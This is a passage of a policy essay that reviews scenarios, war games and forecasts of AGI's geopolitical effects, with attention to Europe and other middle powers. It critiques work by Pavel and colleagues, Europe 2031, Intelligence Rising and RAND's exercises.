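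| Who gains | Several developers | One developer |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | The New '90s |
| US adversaries | Cold War 2 | Authoritarian Advantage |
| Neither | The Wild Frontier | The AGI Coup |
| Nobody, because development halts | The Corked Bottle | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

The Cold War 2 scenario is the clearest example of a world with two blocs. In it, AGI is so expensive that only the United States and China can lead in it, and they end up roughly equal. Each then tries to gain influence by locking other countries into its own AGI. Pavel and colleagues classify the scenario as a gain for America's adversaries because the United States loses the edge it has today.

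The New '90s is the extreme case, in which a single state dominates. AI is much better at finding security flaws than at fixing them, so the US government takes direct control of development instead of letting it spread. Foreign developers are more than a year behind in building AGI and several years behind in using it, and Washington decides who gets access. In Authoritarian Advantage, China leads in using AGI, partly because central control helps it manage the disruption. It wins influence in Africa, Latin America and the Middle East with surveillance technology, infrastructure and shared compute. Meanwhile, the United States turns inward under strain from unemployment and unrest.

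In the coalition scenario, companies and laboratories in the United States, Europe, China and Japan all develop AGI. The United States and its allies restrict their rivals' supply of chips and data, and the United States ends up leading a group of strong partners rather than being one of several independent powers. Europe's position depends on Washington continuing to need its help with the semiconductor supply chain.

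AGI spreads most widely in The Wild Frontier, where it is cheap to build and easy to steal. Companies, criminals and political radicals get it as well as governments, and states as a group lose power. In The Corked Bottle, a serious AI accident leads to a treaty that sets up international monitoring of data centres. The United States and China both sign the treaty, and both evade it.

None of the eight scenarios describes a stable world in which India, Brazil, Japan and the European Union each run their own affairs, because Pavel and colleagues asked how AGI would affect the United States and its adversaries. They considered another end state, in which both sides gain on the rest of the world, but included it in the first two rows, reasoning that one side usually gains more. That end state may be the most important one for India's government. The report never tested orderly multipolarity,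 so its absence from the scenarios is not evidence that it is unlikely.

The more useful result from Pavel and colleagues is that cheap development leads to The Wild Frontier and expensive development leads to Cold War 2. For several independent powers to emerge, then, AGI would need to be cheap enough for a large state but too expensive for a gang. They also leave open whether being first matters, since a fast follower might get most of the benefits.

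### Europe 2031 and its critics

Scenarios written in Europe take the point of view of the dependent state. *Europe 2031* (2026), by Juijn, van Baarsen and colleagues, follows a European official named Caroline through five years in which Europe loses its industry and struggles to fund its welfare systems, and the EU breaks apart. Judith Dada, who proposed that middle powers pool their chokepoints, is a co-author. The United States leads in cognitive AI and China in physical AI, and both put pressure on Europe, according to Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction*.

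In the last step of the scenario described in Schaefer's *Europe's doomsday AI scenario comes alive* (2026), the US vice-president calls the leaders of the Netherlands, France and Germany to demand control of ASML, threatening to cut off the American computing power that Europe runs on, and the EU gives in.

Timing can explain why Europe does not refuse, even though ASML is a chokepoint that should let it. Losing American compute would hurt Europe the same day, but halting ASML's deliveries of new lithography machines would hurt American chip supplies only after some months. Suppose Europe loses 1% of a year's output for every month without American compute, while the United States loses nothing for six months and 1% a month after that. Europe would lose 6% before the United States lost anything. If domestic data centres and open models halved the monthly damage, Europe would lose only 3%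 in that time and might hold out. ASML could shorten the delay by also refusing to service machines already in use. The ending is therefore plausible if Europe has no fallback, but it would not follow from American leadership in AI alone.

Dada's newsletter post on dadalogue, *Europe 2031*, makes clear that the story is not meant as a prediction. A 2034 epilogue imagines how large public investment and more ambitious politics could have prevented the decline. Frederike, in *Europe 2031 is a bet not a forecast*, agrees that the matter is urgent and is also frustrated with slow EU policy. She summarises Europe's three choices in 2031 as becoming an American protectorate, turning to China or fading into irrelevance, and calls the scenario a bet. The description fits, because the recommended spending pays off only if AI develops roughly as the scenario assumes.

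A harsher critic, commenting on *Europe 2031 a response and call for open ended inquiry*, attacks the political modelling and sees a tension between the warnings about vassalage and the proposed remedy. The critic also complains that the American investors Marc Andreessen and David Sacks would not disagree with any of its proposals. This is a fair reason to ask whether the proposals would reduce Europe's dependence or deepen it, though it doesn't show that they are wrong.

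*White flag festival surrender to the AI gods*, from the Dutch think tank Clingendael, describes a future in which every country works for and obeys either America or China. In that future the EU is a vassal whose armed forces use second-rate technology and whose infrastructure runs on systems designed elsewhere. It is hard to see why America and China would never have to compete for so large a client by offering the EU better terms.

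Europe does better in The Plateau, one of five scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. In it, a shortage of data slows progress in 2026, American investment stalls, and Europe builds on open models that are smaller, cheaper and easier to adapt to local languages. Progress did not stall in 2026, but cheap open models did spread. The Plateau belongs in the Adopt for Advantage corner of Carnegie's grid, and Europe's success in the scenario depends on AGI not arriving soon.

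Anthropic's *2028 AI leadership* offers two scenarios for 2028. In the first, democracies have a commanding lead because they tightened controls on compute and disrupted Chinese distillation. In the second, China is competitive near the frontier. Anthropic treats the first as the good outcome and has a commercial interest in it, since distillation helps its competitors. For a middle power that fears a cut-off, the second scenario has the advantage of offering a strong Chinese supplier as an alternative, which Anthropic's framing obscures.

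### What players do in AI races

In a scenario, the author decides what everyone does. In a war game, players make some of those decisions and may do things the designer had not thought of. The longest record comes from Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise about the race to advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totalling almost 200 hours.

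The game normally has four teams: the United States, China and two technology companies. Each turn represents two years. A team chooses up to two policy actions, which can be almost anything, and decides how to spend its research capacity. It can keep either choice secret. A facilitator works out the results, often with dice, using scores for each team's budget and its soft, hard and cyber power. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), a full game takes four to five hours.

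Several patterns recurred:

- American companies usually sided with Washington and Chinese companies with Beijing, so the four teams became two blocs.
- More than one team often reached the most advanced level of AI on the final turn, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues call "winners take all".
- In quite a few games, the bloc that was behind attacked to stop the leader from finishing.
- Stealing models or research secrets was among the most common actions of all.
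- The few agreements to slow down or develop AI jointly usually had at least one defector.

Teams occasionally used cyber power to win a decisive advantage before anyone had built the most advanced AI. Taiwan mattered less than one might expect. In about a third of the most recent games, compute was the main reason for Chinese action against the island, and an invasion set American companies back but did not stop them.

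Early versions of the exercise included teams that neither had advanced AI research nor governed a company that did. These teams had very few useful actions and hardly affected the outcome. Later versions mostly left them out, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that adding more of them might make little difference in reality either.

The war game results are weak evidence about middle powers, because a team can use only the advantages that the rules give it. The standard game combines AI talent, data and compute into a single research score, so a Dutch player would have no lithography monopoly to bargain with unless the facilitator improvised one. India's market and France's nuclear weapons would also count for little in a game about who finishes first.

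The rules shaped other results too. The designers made companies move faster than governments unless the governments planned ahead, so the finding that policy was slow and reactive comes partly from the rules. Facilitators sometimes introduced a research breakthrough as an independent discovery, which helped several teams finish together. The game also ends when somebody deploys the most advanced AI and rolls for its safety, so it doesn't cover the period that Davidson's question is about. Two teams that finish together might not stay level once their economies start to grow at different speeds.

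The same three facilitators designed the game, ran it and wrote up its lessons, and they had filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. Just under half the games took place in Britain, and most players knew more about AI than the general public. The players were mainly Europeans and Americans, who were more at ease in Western roles, so the finding that China behaved more consistently than the United States reflects how Westerners imagine China.

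The record is better evidence about motives. The side that was behind tended to attack because it expected to lose its independence once the other side had finished. Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to think that a treaty protecting the autonomy of both democratic and non-democratic states was critical to a good ending. They admit that a winner might break it. To prevent that, the parties would have to build safeguards into the AI and inspect one another's most secret projects, and no rivals have ever allowed such inspections.

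RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises focus on decisions in Washington. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of one of them. Players acting as advisers to the US president learn that China has started a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company claims to have reached it already and asks for government help. Players who thought the first country to get AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured aggressive measures, even at the risk of a crisis with China. Those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with Beijing.

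No player represented another country. The exercise showed that American policy may depend on whether officials believe in a first-mover advantage, though it could not show whether one exists. Either belief could hurt middle powers. Officials in a race would ration access to AI for security reasons, and officials who wanted an understanding with Beijing might let the two leaders set rules for everybody else.

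A more rigorous game would change one feature at a time. The Futures Lab at CSIS, a US think tank, did this in early 2023 with players who had at least ten years' experience in national security. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis games between nuclear powers, run as a randomised trial that varied how much players knew about a rival's adoption of AI. The level of AI had no observable effect on strategy. That result applies to the AI of 2023, not to AGI, but the method would suit the question of middle powers. A designer could give a European team control of lithography in a randomly chosen half of the games and see whether the great powers treated that team differently.

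### What forecasters have been asked

The meaning of a forecast depends on the exact question. The best-known survey of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024), drew on people who had published at six leading venues. Pavel and colleagues cite its estimate of a 50% chance that machines could do all human tasks by 2047. Other respondents in the same survey were asked when every occupation would be fully automatable, and their 50% date was 2116. Both questions describe something like AGI with robots, yet the answers are 69 years apart. The researchers answered in 2023, before most of the progress that this debate is now about.

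Forecasts of when AGI will arrive also depend on how it is defined. In *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) define it as AI that matches or exceeds people at most, but not necessarily all, economically useful cognitive work. The definition excludes physical work. They find it plausible that AGI in this sense will arrive between 2030 and 2040, or even earlier.

None of these dates shows who would own the machines or who could refuse a demand. Surveys of foreign-policy experts and the public are more relevant to those questions, but respondents asked about the world in 2036 can each make a different, unstated assumption about whether AGI will exist by then. For example, an expert might put the chance of AGI by 2036 at 30%, and the chance of a multipolar world at 80% without AGI and 30% with it. Her overall forecast would be 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 30% = 65%. A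 colleague who thinks AGI makes no difference might also answer 65%. Their survey answers would match even though they disagree about what AGI would do.

A large majority for "multipolar" in such a survey would thus be mostly a forecast about ordinary AI. A more informative survey would ask for two forecasts, one assuming AGI by a given date and one assuming none. It would also define multipolar, since some respondents will apply the word to two dominant powers with many dependent states. Growth forecasts have a related weakness. The Forecasting Research Institute panels' median forecast of 2.5% annual American growth covered many possible futures, so the same people may still expect much faster growth in the few where AGI comes early.

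### Agreement and shared assumptions

Most of the scenarios and games about advanced AI put the United States and China on top and leave everyone else to bargain or obey. This agreement is less impressive because the authors largely drew on one another. Pavel and colleagues begin from earlier scenarios by Kokotajlo, Hendrycks and others. CFG says it modeled its own scenarios partly on RAND's work. Daan Juijn and Michiel Bakker worked on both *Europe 2031* and the report by Negele and colleagues.

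The scenarios also tend to assume that access to AI overwhelmingly determines geopolitical outcomes and that, once AI automates AI research, the leader's advantage can only grow. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* states this premise explicitly. If it is true, any state without frontier AI becomes dependent almost by definition. Scenarios built on this premise can therefore illustrate dependence but are not further evidence for it. A middle power's own exercise can start from a different premise. *AI National Security Scenarios*, from a 2025 workshop co-hosted by Canada's Privy Council Office, includes among its dangers economic and military decline from slow or inadequate adoption of AI, a danger that a government can reduce without owning a frontier model.

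Disagreements between the methods are more informative, and the methods disagree most sharply about secrecy. In Chokepoint World, the leading laboratories protect their models and methods, so the gap widens. In Intelligence Rising, they nearly always fail to protect them, and theft often lets the second bloc catch up just before the game ends. If the players are right about theft, domination by one state is less likely than the growth arguments suggest. But in the game, stealing a frontier model took strong cyber power, which mainly the American and Chinese teams had, and running such a model takes a great deal of compute. Theft of this kind would produce two dominant states instead of one, but would do little for France or India.
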